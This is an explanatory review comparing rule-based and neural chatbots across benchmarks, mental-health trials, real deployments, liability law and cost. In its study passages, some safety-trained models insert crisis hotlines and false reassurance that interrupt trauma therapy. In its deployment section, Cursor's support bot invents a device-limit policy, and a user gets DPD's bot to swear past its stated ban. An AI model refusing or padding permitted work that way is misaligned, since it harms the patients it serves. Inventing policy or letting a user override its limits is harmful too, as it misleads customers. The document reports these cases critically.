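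Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for users. It takes about 14 seconds per reply, compared with 4 seconds for the judging model, and it checks one message at a time, so it can miss a danger that builds up over a conversation. They have not tested the wording of the fallback messages, which a person in crisis would read. The system does give a reason for every blocked reply, listing the rule that failed and the facts behind it. Developers can then correct the model's question when a fact is wrong, and clinicians can rewrite a faulty rule.

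## Measured reliability and safety against rule-based systems

Written rules take work to maintain and sometimes block good replies, so it matters how rule-based and neural systems compare on the same task. Researchers have compared them directly on describing data in words, small talk and mental-health support. Most of these comparisons date from 2017 to 2023, when neural generators were much weaker than they are now.

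### Restaurant descriptions in the E2E challenge

The largest comparison is the 2017 E2E challenge, in which research groups and companies built systems to describe restaurants from records like Cotto's. Seventeen institutions entered 62 systems (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*). People judged 20 of them, plus the organisers' own system, TGen. Twelve of the 20 were sequence-to-sequence networks, three learned from data in other ways, and five used rules or templates.

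The organisers first measured how much each system's wording overlapped with human descriptions. Crowd workers then ranked descriptions of the same restaurant by overall quality with the record shown and, in a separate task, by naturalness without it. Finally, a pattern-matching script estimated how many descriptions expressed every value in the record and added nothing. The table shows five of the 21 systems. A range such as 2–4 means the system's exact rank is uncertain.

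| System | Method | Overlap rank | Quality rank | Naturalness rank | Complete and correct (script) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural, checks drafts against the record | 2 | 1 | 2–3 | 91% |
| Sheff2 | Neural, no check | 19 | 20–21 | 1 | 5% |
| TUDA | Templates written by hand | 14 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 100% |
| DANGNT | Hand-written rules | 11 | 3–5 | 5–8 | 88% |
| FORGe3 | Templates extracted from the training texts | 18 | 15–16 | 20–21 | 41% |

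Neural systems came first on every ranking (TGen had the highest overlap), and the top ten systems on overlap had all learned from data. But overlap correlated only weakly with the crowd workers' judgements (below 0.2). TUDA's hand-written templates came 14th on overlap but between second and fourth on quality. The organisers treat the 13 systems after Slug as one group because their ranges intersect, so TUDA's lead within that group is uncertain. Five neural systems ranked below the whole group.

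Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness but near the bottom for quality. Given a coffee shop called Clowns with a rating of 3 out of 5, it wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." The naturalness rating covered only whether a native speaker could have written the sentence, and one easily could have written this. Workers who checked by hand for omissions and additions judged 26% of Sheff2's descriptions complete and correct, compared with 5% by the script's count. Neither figure is exact, since the script misses unusual wordings and nobody checked the workers' answers, but Sheff2 ranked last on both measures.

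Every sequence-to-sequence system that checked its drafts against the record while decoding ranked above every one that did not. Template systems varied just as widely. TUDA's developers wrote their templates by hand, while FORGe3's developers extracted theirs from the crowd workers' descriptions. Dušek and colleagues suspect that FORGe3's templates inherited some of the noise in those descriptions. A template is therefore reliable only if somebody has checked it against the data. TUDA was also the most monotonous system. Its descriptions used 57 different words and symbols, not counting restaurant names, while the human descriptions used 1,079. This narrow range of wording also helped TUDA get a perfect score, because the script's patterns could cover all of it.

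### Biographies from a knowledge graph

For *An evaluation of template and ML-based generation of user-readable text*, Mahlaza, Keet and colleagues (2021) built two systems that write short biographies from facts in a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts). One used templates and the other used a sequence-to-sequence network. Twenty-nine people who passed an attention check rated nearly 70 texts from each system, and as many human-written ones, on a scale from 1 to 5.

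| Source of the text | Quality | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 3.74 | 3.73 |
| Neural network | 3.64 | 3.60 |
| People | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The templates scored slightly higher than the network on naturalness and quality, but only the difference in naturalness was statistically significant. The researchers advise caution even about that result because the ratings did not meet the test's assumptions. They conclude that both methods are viable.

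The neural and template texts differed more in their errors than in their ratings. Of 68 neural texts, 61 left out at least one fact, and 14 of these also contained invented information. The template texts also left out facts, because writing templates took so long that the researchers covered only 75% of the training data, but they contained no invented information. One neural biography stated that a South African footballer made his debut in a "2-2 win over Manchester City". It still scored 3.7 for quality, compared with 4.3 for the template version.

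Mahlaza and colleagues found no significant link between omitted or invented facts and low ratings. Only seven neural texts had neither fault, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Even so, a company should not treat customer satisfaction as evidence of accuracy, because a customer who has to ask about a refund deadline is unlikely to recognise a wrong answer.

### Scripts and networks in the Alexa Prize

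The Alexa Prize was an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for small talk. Alexa users talked to a randomly chosen chatbot and could rate it from 1 to 5. None of the top three chatbots in the competition before 2019 used neural generation, according to *Neural Generation Meets Real People: Towards Emotionally Engaging Mixed-Initiative Conversations* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020). The team's own chatbot, Chirpy Cardinal, entered in 2019 and combined scripts with neural networks. It averaged 3.6, within 0.1 of the highest-rated entries.

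The Stanford team analysed how a conversation's rating varied with the number of replies each module contributed. Among the modules for general conversation, the more heavily scripted ones, such as those for films and the coronavirus, were more positively associated with ratings than less scripted ones, such as those for opinions and Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia module used a neural network to rephrase passages in a conversational style, and the results were sometimes false or nonsensical.

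This is weak evidence in favour of scripts, because the software did not assign modules at random and people who like talking about films may have been easier to please. The network was also a version of GPT-2, which is very small by current standards.

In the 2023 competition, Lins, Reddy and colleagues instead removed most of the rules, had several neural models answer each message and used another model to pick the best reply. In *From Hybrid Dialogers to Neural Responders*, they write that this design "potentially outperforms" scripted ones. Their measurements don't test that claim, because they show only how well a model predicts the words of example conversations. After further training, one model's accuracy at this task rose from 57% to 71% on the team's own examples but fell from 57% to 39% on a standard collection. The team also kept some scripts, including the greeting and the replies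 that steer users away from sensitive topics.

### Outcomes in mental-health support

Mental-health researchers have tested whether chatbot users get better, which matters more than ratings. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combines 15 studies published between 2020 and 2025, nine of rule-based chatbots and six of chatbots built on large language models. The table gives the improvement over a control group in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

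| Symptoms | Rule-based | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51), 8 studies | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55), 3 studies |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37), 8 studies | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76), 5 studies |

Only the rule-based chatbots' effect on depression is statistically significant. The generative chatbots have the higher estimates, and the difference between the two types is not significant for either condition, so these results do not show that only rule-based chatbots work. The intervals for generative chatbots are so wide that they include both serious harm and a very large benefit.

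The comparison is also indirect, because most of the studies compared one type of chatbot with something else, such as a waiting list, a self-help book or human care, and the mix of these alternatives differed between the two types. For depression, the rule-based chatbots did better than no treatment but not significantly better than a book. The review excluded people at risk of suicide, so it provides no evidence on how either type handles a crisis.

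A second review, *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), covered adolescents and young adults and found a similar pattern for depression. Chatbots that select stored replies had the strongest and most reliable effect, and rule-based chatbots had a smaller but significant one. Generative chatbots had a potentially large effect, but the interval was wide and included zero. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, calls the evidence on symptoms inconclusive, partly because many underlying studies had a high or unclear risk of bias.

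Generative chatbots have also had less clinical testing than rule-based ones. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which 50% of studies of rule-based chatbots tested clinical efficacy, compared with 16% of studies of chatbots based on large language models.

### Two versions of Woebot

The most direct comparison is a randomised trial of Woebot, a chatbot that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. In October and November 2023, Campellone, Flom and colleagues gave 81 adults a generative version and 79 a rule-based version for two weeks (*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 2025).

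| Measure | Generative | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 32) | 23.5 | 24.0 |
| Bond with the chatbot after two weeks (1 to 5) | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| User's problem understood correctly | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
| Average number of exchanges | 267 | 342 |

Both versions summarised the user's problem and asked whether the summary was right, so users decided whether Woebot had understood. The large gap between the versions on this measure had no visible effect on satisfaction. The trial was too small to establish differences between the groups, and it did not measure whether users' symptoms improved.

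The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies and found no medical advice, diagnoses, offensive language or answers to off-topic questions. They found four undesirable replies of other kinds. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written a message in Spanish, and the fourth told a hungover user that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". In the results section, the researchers count none of the four as a breach of their safeguards, but in the discussion they call the three Spanish replies "a guardrail break".

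Classifiers in the trial screened every message, and the system never sent worrying ones to the model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Software then checked each reply for format and banned words. The trial excluded people who had a plan or intent to kill themselves, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. All the researchers worked for Woebot's developer. Their result supports a carefully constrained hybrid system for people who are not in acute danger, rather than an unrestricted generator.

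In 2026, Suhas BN and colleagues tested four generative models on 250 harder scenarios, drawn from a trauma therapy in which patients deliberately relive a distressing memory. The study did not include a rule-based system for comparison. A panel of three language models gave the replies nearly perfect scores for acknowledging the patient's feelings. But in the most severe scenarios, three of the four models scored only 0.22 to 0.33 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness. They calmed patients mid-exercise, offered false reassurance or inserted crisis hotlines, all of which interrupt the treatment. The researchers attribute this to safety training. A written rule that adds a hotline to every conversation with a distressed patient would interrupt the treatment in the same way.

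### Tessa: generative replies in a scripted system

Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Psychologists led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University in St. Louis wrote its script, and the company Cass ran it. In a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder, those who used Tessa became somewhat less concerned about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, then offered it to the public.

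In May 2023, when NEDA was about to close its telephone helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell published Tessa's replies to her. The chatbot had recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weighing herself regularly. Maxwell had recovered from an eating disorder and said that such advice would have endangered her when she was ill. NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May.

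The advice was not in the psychologists' script. Cass's chief executive told NPR the company had added a generative AI question-and-answer feature during an upgrade the year before. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have approved it.

The trial had tested an earlier version of Tessa. People could vouch for the chatbot's replies only while all of them came from the script, so adding a single generative feature meant they could no longer vouch for the chatbot as a whole. A general safety test might well have missed the problem, because a moderate calorie deficit is ordinary advice for many adults and dangerous mainly for the people Tessa was meant to help. Lyu and colleagues mention a safety filter later built in response to Tessa, and their own rule against numeric targets is meant to catch this kind of reply.

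### Service agents and repeated success

Current service agents also change bookings and issue refunds, so tests must cover their actions as well as their text. The company Sierra introduced τ-bench ("tau-bench") for this purpose in 2024. It originally covered online shopping and an airline, and later versions added other industries, including telecoms and banking.

Each task involves the agent under test, a language model that plays the customer, and a database. The agent receives tools for reading and editing the database and a written policy, such as a rule that the cheapest tickets cannot be changed. The simulated customer has a goal and reveals details gradually, as a real customer would. At the end, software checks that the database matches the correct final state and that the agent gave the customer any information the task required, so an agent that issues a forbidden refund fails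 even if its replies are polite.

The usual score, pass^1, is the average success rate on a single attempt. The stricter pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three successes in four attempts, pass^2 is C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 3/6, or 50%. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks.

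An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, independently at each attempt, has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. An agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. Any agent with a pass^1 of 90% has a pass^8 between these two figures. The second agent is much easier to manage, because staff can find out which requests it gets wrong and handle those themselves. A purely rule-based agent that receives the same messages and data each time either always succeeds at a task or always fails, so its pass^8 equals its pass^1.

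In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded at fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 for shopping was below 25%. Models soon improved a great deal, and in August 2025 OpenAI reported 96.7% for GPT-5 on the telecoms tasks. That score is for single attempts, so the pass^8 could be anywhere from 76% to 97%. The simulated customers are also models, which may be more patient and clearer than real people. The benchmark includes no rule-based system for comparison, so its scores measure how well neural agents follow a policy but not whether a scripted system would have served the same customers better.

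### How rule-based systems fail

The most common complaint about scripted systems is that they do not understand. In the Woebot trial, the rule-based version misunderstood 80 of 258 problems (31%). In these cases, users described a personal problem in their own words and received a summary of a different one. A review of the script would have found nothing wrong, because its wording was harmless.

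A system can detect that it has not understood a user and still have no useful reply. When Chirpy Cardinal had nothing better, it gave a line such as "Sorry, I'm not sure how to answer that", which its developers thought made users feel ignored. They added a GPT-2 model to write more responsive fallbacks, but conversations that used either kind had lower ratings. The fallbacks may not have caused the lower ratings, because the software used them only when no other module had a good reply. A system can also run out of scripted material. Ratings for Chirpy Cardinal rose with the length of the conversation and then fell, possibly for this reason.

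Other scripts stay in use after everyone has forgotten them. In early 2026, customers of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths reported that its assistant, Olive, had started talking about its mother. The remarks sounded like a generative model going off topic. Woolworths said an employee had written them several years earlier as a friendly response to customers' dates of birth, and that it had since removed them. Staff could have read these lines at any time, but evidently nobody had done so recently.

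Rule-based systems also repeat their errors. One of Mahlaza's template texts reads "Xu Huaiwen (born August 2 1975) is from Germany$$China." The software apparently printed the symbol that separates two entries in a list. If so, it would do the same for everyone with two nationalities until a developer corrected all the texts by changing one line of code. A mistake in an airline's refund template would likewise affect every customer the template applied to. A rule-based error can therefore do more damage than an occasional neural one, but it is also easier to notice and trace.

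These failures are hard to compare with those of neural systems because researchers seldom count the two in the same way. A safety review of Woebot's replies would count a false medical claim as a failure, but not a harmless reply to the wrong problem. The scripted system will therefore score better than a generative one if an evaluation counts only harmful sentences, and worse if it counts only whether users felt understood.

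### Why identical questions can get different answers

Neural generators need repeated testing because they can give different answers to the same question. The main cause is sampling. The context can also differ without the customer noticing, for example because it contains today's date, a newly retrieved document or an edited system prompt. The provider may also have updated the model.

Even with greedy decoding, which removes the random draw, the same prompt can produce different replies because computers round decimal numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding difference can change which one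 is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice.

In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to an open model, Qwen3-235B, at a temperature of zero, and received 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on other requests processed at the same time, all 1,000 replies were the same.

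Identical replies make errors easier to reproduce, but they can all be wrong. The judging model that Lyu and colleagues tested gave the same verdicts in three runs with greedy decoding, including those that wrongly required crisis resources that were already there. A customer who rewords the question can still get a different answer.

### What reading and sampling can prove

A reviewer can prove that a template system never makes a particular promise, even to customers who try to trick it, by reading its templates and permitted values. But reading them does not show whether the system picks the right template. The part that interprets the customer's message has to be tested on examples, as a neural generator does, particularly if it is a trained classifier.

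For a generator, sampling is the only option, and the earlier figure of 0.3% for 1,000 clean tests follows from a general rule. If the generator fails with probability p on each test, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. So 100 tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, and 10,000 rule out rates above about 0.03%. More tests lower this limit but never bring it to zero.

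For Woebot's 2,207 replies without a violation, the formula gives an upper limit of about 0.14%. But the replies came from only 81 people, and replies to the same person are not independent. Someone who never mentions medication gives the model no occasion to offer medical advice, however many messages they send. If each person counts as a single test, the limit is 3/81, or 3.7%. The appropriate figure is between the two, and it applies only to people like those in the trial.

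Comparing two systems takes even more tests. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* (2026) put questions about diabetic nerve pain to five public chatbots and classified 28 of the 300 replies as unsafe or potentially unsafe, six of them seriously so. With only 60 replies per chatbot, the rates ranged from 5% (three replies) for ChatGPT to 15% (nine replies) for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, and the differences among the five were not statistically significant. The paper rightly warns that this does not show that the chatbots are equally safe.

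By a standard calculation, researchers need about 140 independent replies from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 5% and 15%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, one system is twice as dangerous as the other, but researchers need about 23,500 replies from each to have the same chance of detecting the difference. Few research groups can have experts read 47,000 replies. A company with a large service could collect that many in a few weeks, but it would still have to find the errors.

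### The missing comparison with 2026 models

None of the direct comparisons in this section includes a model released in 2026. The neural systems in the E2E challenge and the biography experiment were small networks trained for a single task, Chirpy Cardinal used GPT-2, and Woebot's generative version used a model from 2022. Du and colleagues searched for studies only up to July 2025. These comparisons therefore don't measure how often a current model would make an error that a scripted system avoids.

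Newer studies mostly compare generative systems with each other. For example, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a generative therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a group that only filled in questionnaires. This design is sensible if the realistic alternative is ChatGPT, which people can already use, but it doesn't show whether a clinic with a working scripted chatbot should switch to a generative one.

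Handschuh and colleagues' simulated interviews from 2026 come closest to a proper test, since they compared a written flow with a model working alone. But the flow also relied on neural models to phrase questions and judge answers, and the experiment involved no real customers. A proper test would randomly assign real customers to a current model or a well-maintained scripted system. It would record false statements, unanswered requests and harm in the same way for both, and continue through at least one model update.

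## Deciding what to deploy to the public

Without a trial that compares a current model with a well-maintained script on real customers, a company has to choose between them on other grounds, such as what happened to organisations that have already deployed chatbots, who is legally responsible for a false reply, and its own costs.

### What happened to four deployers

Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page on which the airline ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not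 pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

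Moffatt won C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually add up to damages of C$670.88, so two slips in the tribunal's arithmetic seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, although journalists often present this case as an AI hallucination. The false sentence may have come from a template that nobody had compared with the policy page. If so, everyone who asked the same question read the same mistake.

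New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to help business owners check local rules. In 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that following its answers would have meant breaking the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the bot told users that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could discriminate against tenants with federal housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. It also got the minimum wage wrong.

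The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes Kevin Kim, New York City's commissioner for small business services, alluding to the Air Canada chatbot case and saying, "That can't happen to government." The city added disclaimers to its own chatbot, improved some answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer. Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", and by 4 February the city had taken it down. Building its foundations had reportedly cost almost $600,000.

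City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reports that New York has kept other AI tools. In the city's 311 app, for example, residents can upload a photo of a problem, and Microsoft's software matches it to a type of service request. The software can choose the wrong type, but it can't present residents with a made-up law.

In January 2024, a chatbot run by the parcel company DPD failed to connect Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician looking for a parcel, with a member of staff, and he began to experiment with it. At his request, it wrote a poem about how useless it was, called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" and swore, although it had just said it was not allowed to. *AI chatbot calls itself 'useless,' writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately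 disabled the AI element. The ban on swearing was evidently a soft constraint that the user's request overrode.

The AI coding tool Cursor lost customers because its support bot invented a policy. In April 2025 a fault kept logging users out when they switched devices. The bot, "Sam", emailed users who asked why and, according to eWeek, described a limit of "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Sharon Goldman (2025) writes in *A customer support AI went rogue* that users reported cancelling their subscriptions before a co-founder apologised on Reddit. Cursor was still investigating the fault, so the bot could not have retrieved the correct answer from any document. A scripted bot would probably have had no answer either, but it would not have invented a policy.

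These cases became news because they were striking, so they are not evidence of how often chatbots fail. They do show how much the harm can vary. DPD was embarrassed and Cursor lost revenue, but MyCity's answers could have harmed even people who had never used it, such as waiters and tenants.

Shops face the less conspicuous risk of giving customers outdated prices. The University of Sydney's *Woolworths AI agent rambled about its mother* (2026) warns that this can happen when an assistant has a weak connection to the company's data.

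### Who is responsible for a false reply

A false reply can harm the customer who relies on it or the person it describes. The two have different legal claims, and the law is clearer on the customer's.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
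4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. The customer lost something as a result.

A company can still defend itself on the third and fourth points. If it had tested its chatbot thoroughly, it could argue that it took reasonable care, and a clear warning might make it less reasonable to rely on the reply. The tribunal did not say how much testing would have been enough. It also did not decide whether contract terms can exclude liability, because Air Canada referred to its terms but did not submit them.

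Business Law Today points out that a tribunal made this decision, not a court. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the reasoning doesn't depend on how the chatbot works. A company should assume that its chatbot's promises count as its own.

Defamation law protects people and companies from damaging false statements about them. Courts have reached different results in cases about chatbots. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and its reply falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the court's three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have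 taken the reply as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not prove any recoverable damages.

The journalist knew ChatGPT's limitations, had seen several warnings and soon concluded that the claim was false. Eric Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks such a weak case offers limited guidance, but notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits like this one will fail. Tedone doubts that courts will always give disclaimers so much weight, because people may come to trust AI more and check it less.

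A German court gave much less weight to the reader's ability to check. In January 2026, searches for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI overview, Google's summary above the search results. It began by saying that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The model had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the linked pages connected those companies with the publisher. In May, the Regional Court of Munich (LG München I, 2026) prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

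The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because the overview presented conclusions in its own words and structure, and some of those conclusions appeared in none of the sources. Google argued that users could check the links and knew they should not trust AI blindly. The court answered that people are normally liable for a statement even if further research could disprove it, and that an overview would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The overview contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might have affected the ruling.

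This type of order does not require the court to find fault, so careful testing would not have been a defence. Google's response to the complaint also counted against it. The publishers wrote to the company on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, and the publishers then used its online form. On 24 February, Google asked them for more information. Later overviews warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the other companies, but the court still issued the order.

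Such an order requires local correction, because the company must stop one false claim, in every wording, without disabling the rest of the service. This is easy with templates but hard with a neural generator. The court suggested a kind of output check, in which Google could compare its statements with the pages they were based on.

Google plans to appeal, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026). A Berlin court has since taken a different view. On 1 June 2026 it declined to treat AI search summaries as the operator's own commercial communication, because users understand them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts the two decisions, but the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so the courts answered slightly different questions. The law firm suggests that the duty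 to investigate complaints may eventually matter more to companies than whether the summaries count as their own words.

In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to pursue a defamation claim against Google. He says that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, generated false statements about him, including that he had committed sexual assault. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but said that its early stages depended on ordinary precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). She has not decided whether Google is liable.

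The defamation cases all involve companies that make AI models, not businesses that use them. But a passenger who asks an airline about a refund is more like someone using a search engine than a sceptical journalist. An airline that relies on the warning "answers may be inaccurate" is therefore taking a legal risk, and also telling customers not to rely on the answers they came for.

### Disclosure rules and the American inquiry

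Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, which is meant for bots like Cursor's "Sam". Scripted bots can mislead people in the same way. RNZ (2026) quotes an X user who said that Woolworths' assistant, Olive, "kept claiming to be a real person" when the user's mother contacted it.

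The duty concerns who is answering, not whether the answer is true. The policy would still have been false if Sam had signed as a bot, though some customers might have questioned it.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Unlike a ruling, the investigation gives businesses no new standard for what a chatbot may say, but it does mean that a developer may have to show a regulator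 what it knew about its model's failures.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company is choosing between two bots. (All the numbers are invented.) The scripted bot passes 60% of conversations to staff, at $5 each. The neural bot passes on only 20%, but in 0.5% of all conversations it makes a false commitment that the company has to pay for. The average cost of a conversation is

cost = h × s + e × L

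where h is the share of conversations that go to staff, s the cost of each of these, e the rate of false commitments and L the average cost of one. If the scripted bot makes no false commitments:

- Scripted bot: 0.60 × $5 = $3.00
- Neural bot: 0.20 × $5 + 0.005 × L = $1.00 + 0.005L

The two cost the same when 0.005L = $2.00, so L = $400. The neural bot is cheaper if a false commitment costs less than $400 on average.

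But scripted bots make errors too, as Air Canada's may have done. If the subscripts S and N stand for the scripted and neural bots, and a false commitment costs the same from either, the break-even cost is

L = (h_S − h_N) × s / (e_N − e_S)

| Neural bot's error rate | Scripted bot makes no errors | Scripted bot errs in 0.1% | Scripted bot errs in 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $4,000 | neural always cheaper | neural always cheaper |
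| 0.1% | $2,000 | neural always cheaper | neural always cheaper |
| 0.5% | $400 | $500 | $1,000 |
| 1% | $200 | $222 | $286 |
| 2% | $100 | $105 | $118 |

The result depends heavily on the neural bot's error rate, which is hard to measure. If a company finds five false commitments in 1,000 test conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%. If the scripted bot makes no errors, the break-even cost per error could be anywhere from $170 to $1,230. A company whose errors cost about $400 each would learn almost nothing from this test about which bot is cheaper.

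The average cost of an error is just as uncertain, because a few expensive errors can dominate it. If 99 false commitments cost $50 each and the hundredth costs $50,000, the average is about $550. The neural bot would then be the more expensive choice, even though almost every error the company sees costs little. Moffatt's award was about US$600 at the time, not counting the cost of staff or publicity. But most customers with a complaint of that size never go to a tribunal.

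The handover rates can also differ from those in the example. Think with Google, in a case study that promotes Google's own chatbot software, reports that an earlier DPD bot automated 55% of queries. That would have left 45% to staff, rather than the example's 60%, which lowers the break-even cost from $400 to $250. A neural bot is therefore harder to justify when the scripted alternative is good.

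A hybrid system can cost less than either the neural or the scripted bot. Suppose a neural model interprets the messages but a template states every commitment. If this system passes 25% of conversations to staff and makes a false commitment in 0.05%, it costs $1.25 + 0.0005L per conversation. That is less than the neural bot whenever an error costs more than about $56, and less than the scripted bot whenever an error costs less than $3,500. At $400 per error, the hybrid costs $1.45 per conversation, while each of the others costs $3.00. These invented rates favour the hybrid, and the formula leaves out the cost of building it. But the range is so wide that the hybrid would probably still be the cheapest option for some error costs even if its rates were considerably worse.

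### Five criteria

The formula counts only what the company pays. For a service to the public, the choice depends on five things:

- *The cost of a wrong statement.* This should include costs to other people. If an employer had followed MyCity's advice on tips, the workers would have paid for the error, and the city's accounts would not have shown it.
- *Whether the user can check.* A resident can see at once that the 311 app has labelled a pothole as graffiti. A customer who reads about a refund deadline usually cannot tell that it is wrong, or finds out only after acting on it.
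- *The range of requests.* Staff can write out the answers to fifty common questions. They cannot do that for every combination of family, income and illness.
- *The need for exact wording.* Some sentences create an obligation, and others, such as a dosage, are dangerous if a word changes.
- *The availability of staff.* Handing over a conversation is safe only if somebody answers. DPD's chatbot turned to poetry after it had failed to find Beauchamp a person.

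Applied to four services, they give quite different pictures:

| Service | Cost of an error | Can the user check? | Range of requests | Exact wording | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather reply | Usually low | Often, but not in advance | Narrow subject, many combinations | Only for warnings | Not needed |
| Airline refund | Hundreds of dollars | Rarely before paying | Varied questions, few outcomes | Yes, for conditions | Usually available |
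| Benefits advice | Possibly months of income | Rarely | Very wide | Yes, for decisions and deadlines | Often scarce |
| Crisis support | Possibly a life | No | Very wide | Yes, for emergency contacts | Essential |

A neural generator can write weather replies, with a check on its output and a template to fall back on, as in Facebook's system. Describing a moderate shower as light does little harm, but a mistake in an official storm warning could be dangerous, so the software should insert the warning word for word.

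Customers ask about refunds in many ways, but only a few answers are possible, so a company can use a neural model to interpret the message, written rules to determine the result and a template to word the reply. The company should also check the template against its policy page, since Air Canada lost its case because its chatbot contradicted that page.

Benefits advice is the hardest of the four, because the answers vary as much as the questions and an error can leave someone unable to pay their rent. A general-purpose generator with a disclaimer, which is roughly what New York tried, is a poor choice. The agency can use a neural model to find and quote the relevant official passage, and a written flow like the Danish prototype to handle questions about eligibility. The system should not state that someone is ineligible unless the rules have produced that result. Even an accurate quotation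 can mislead someone it does not apply to, so difficult cases still need an adviser.

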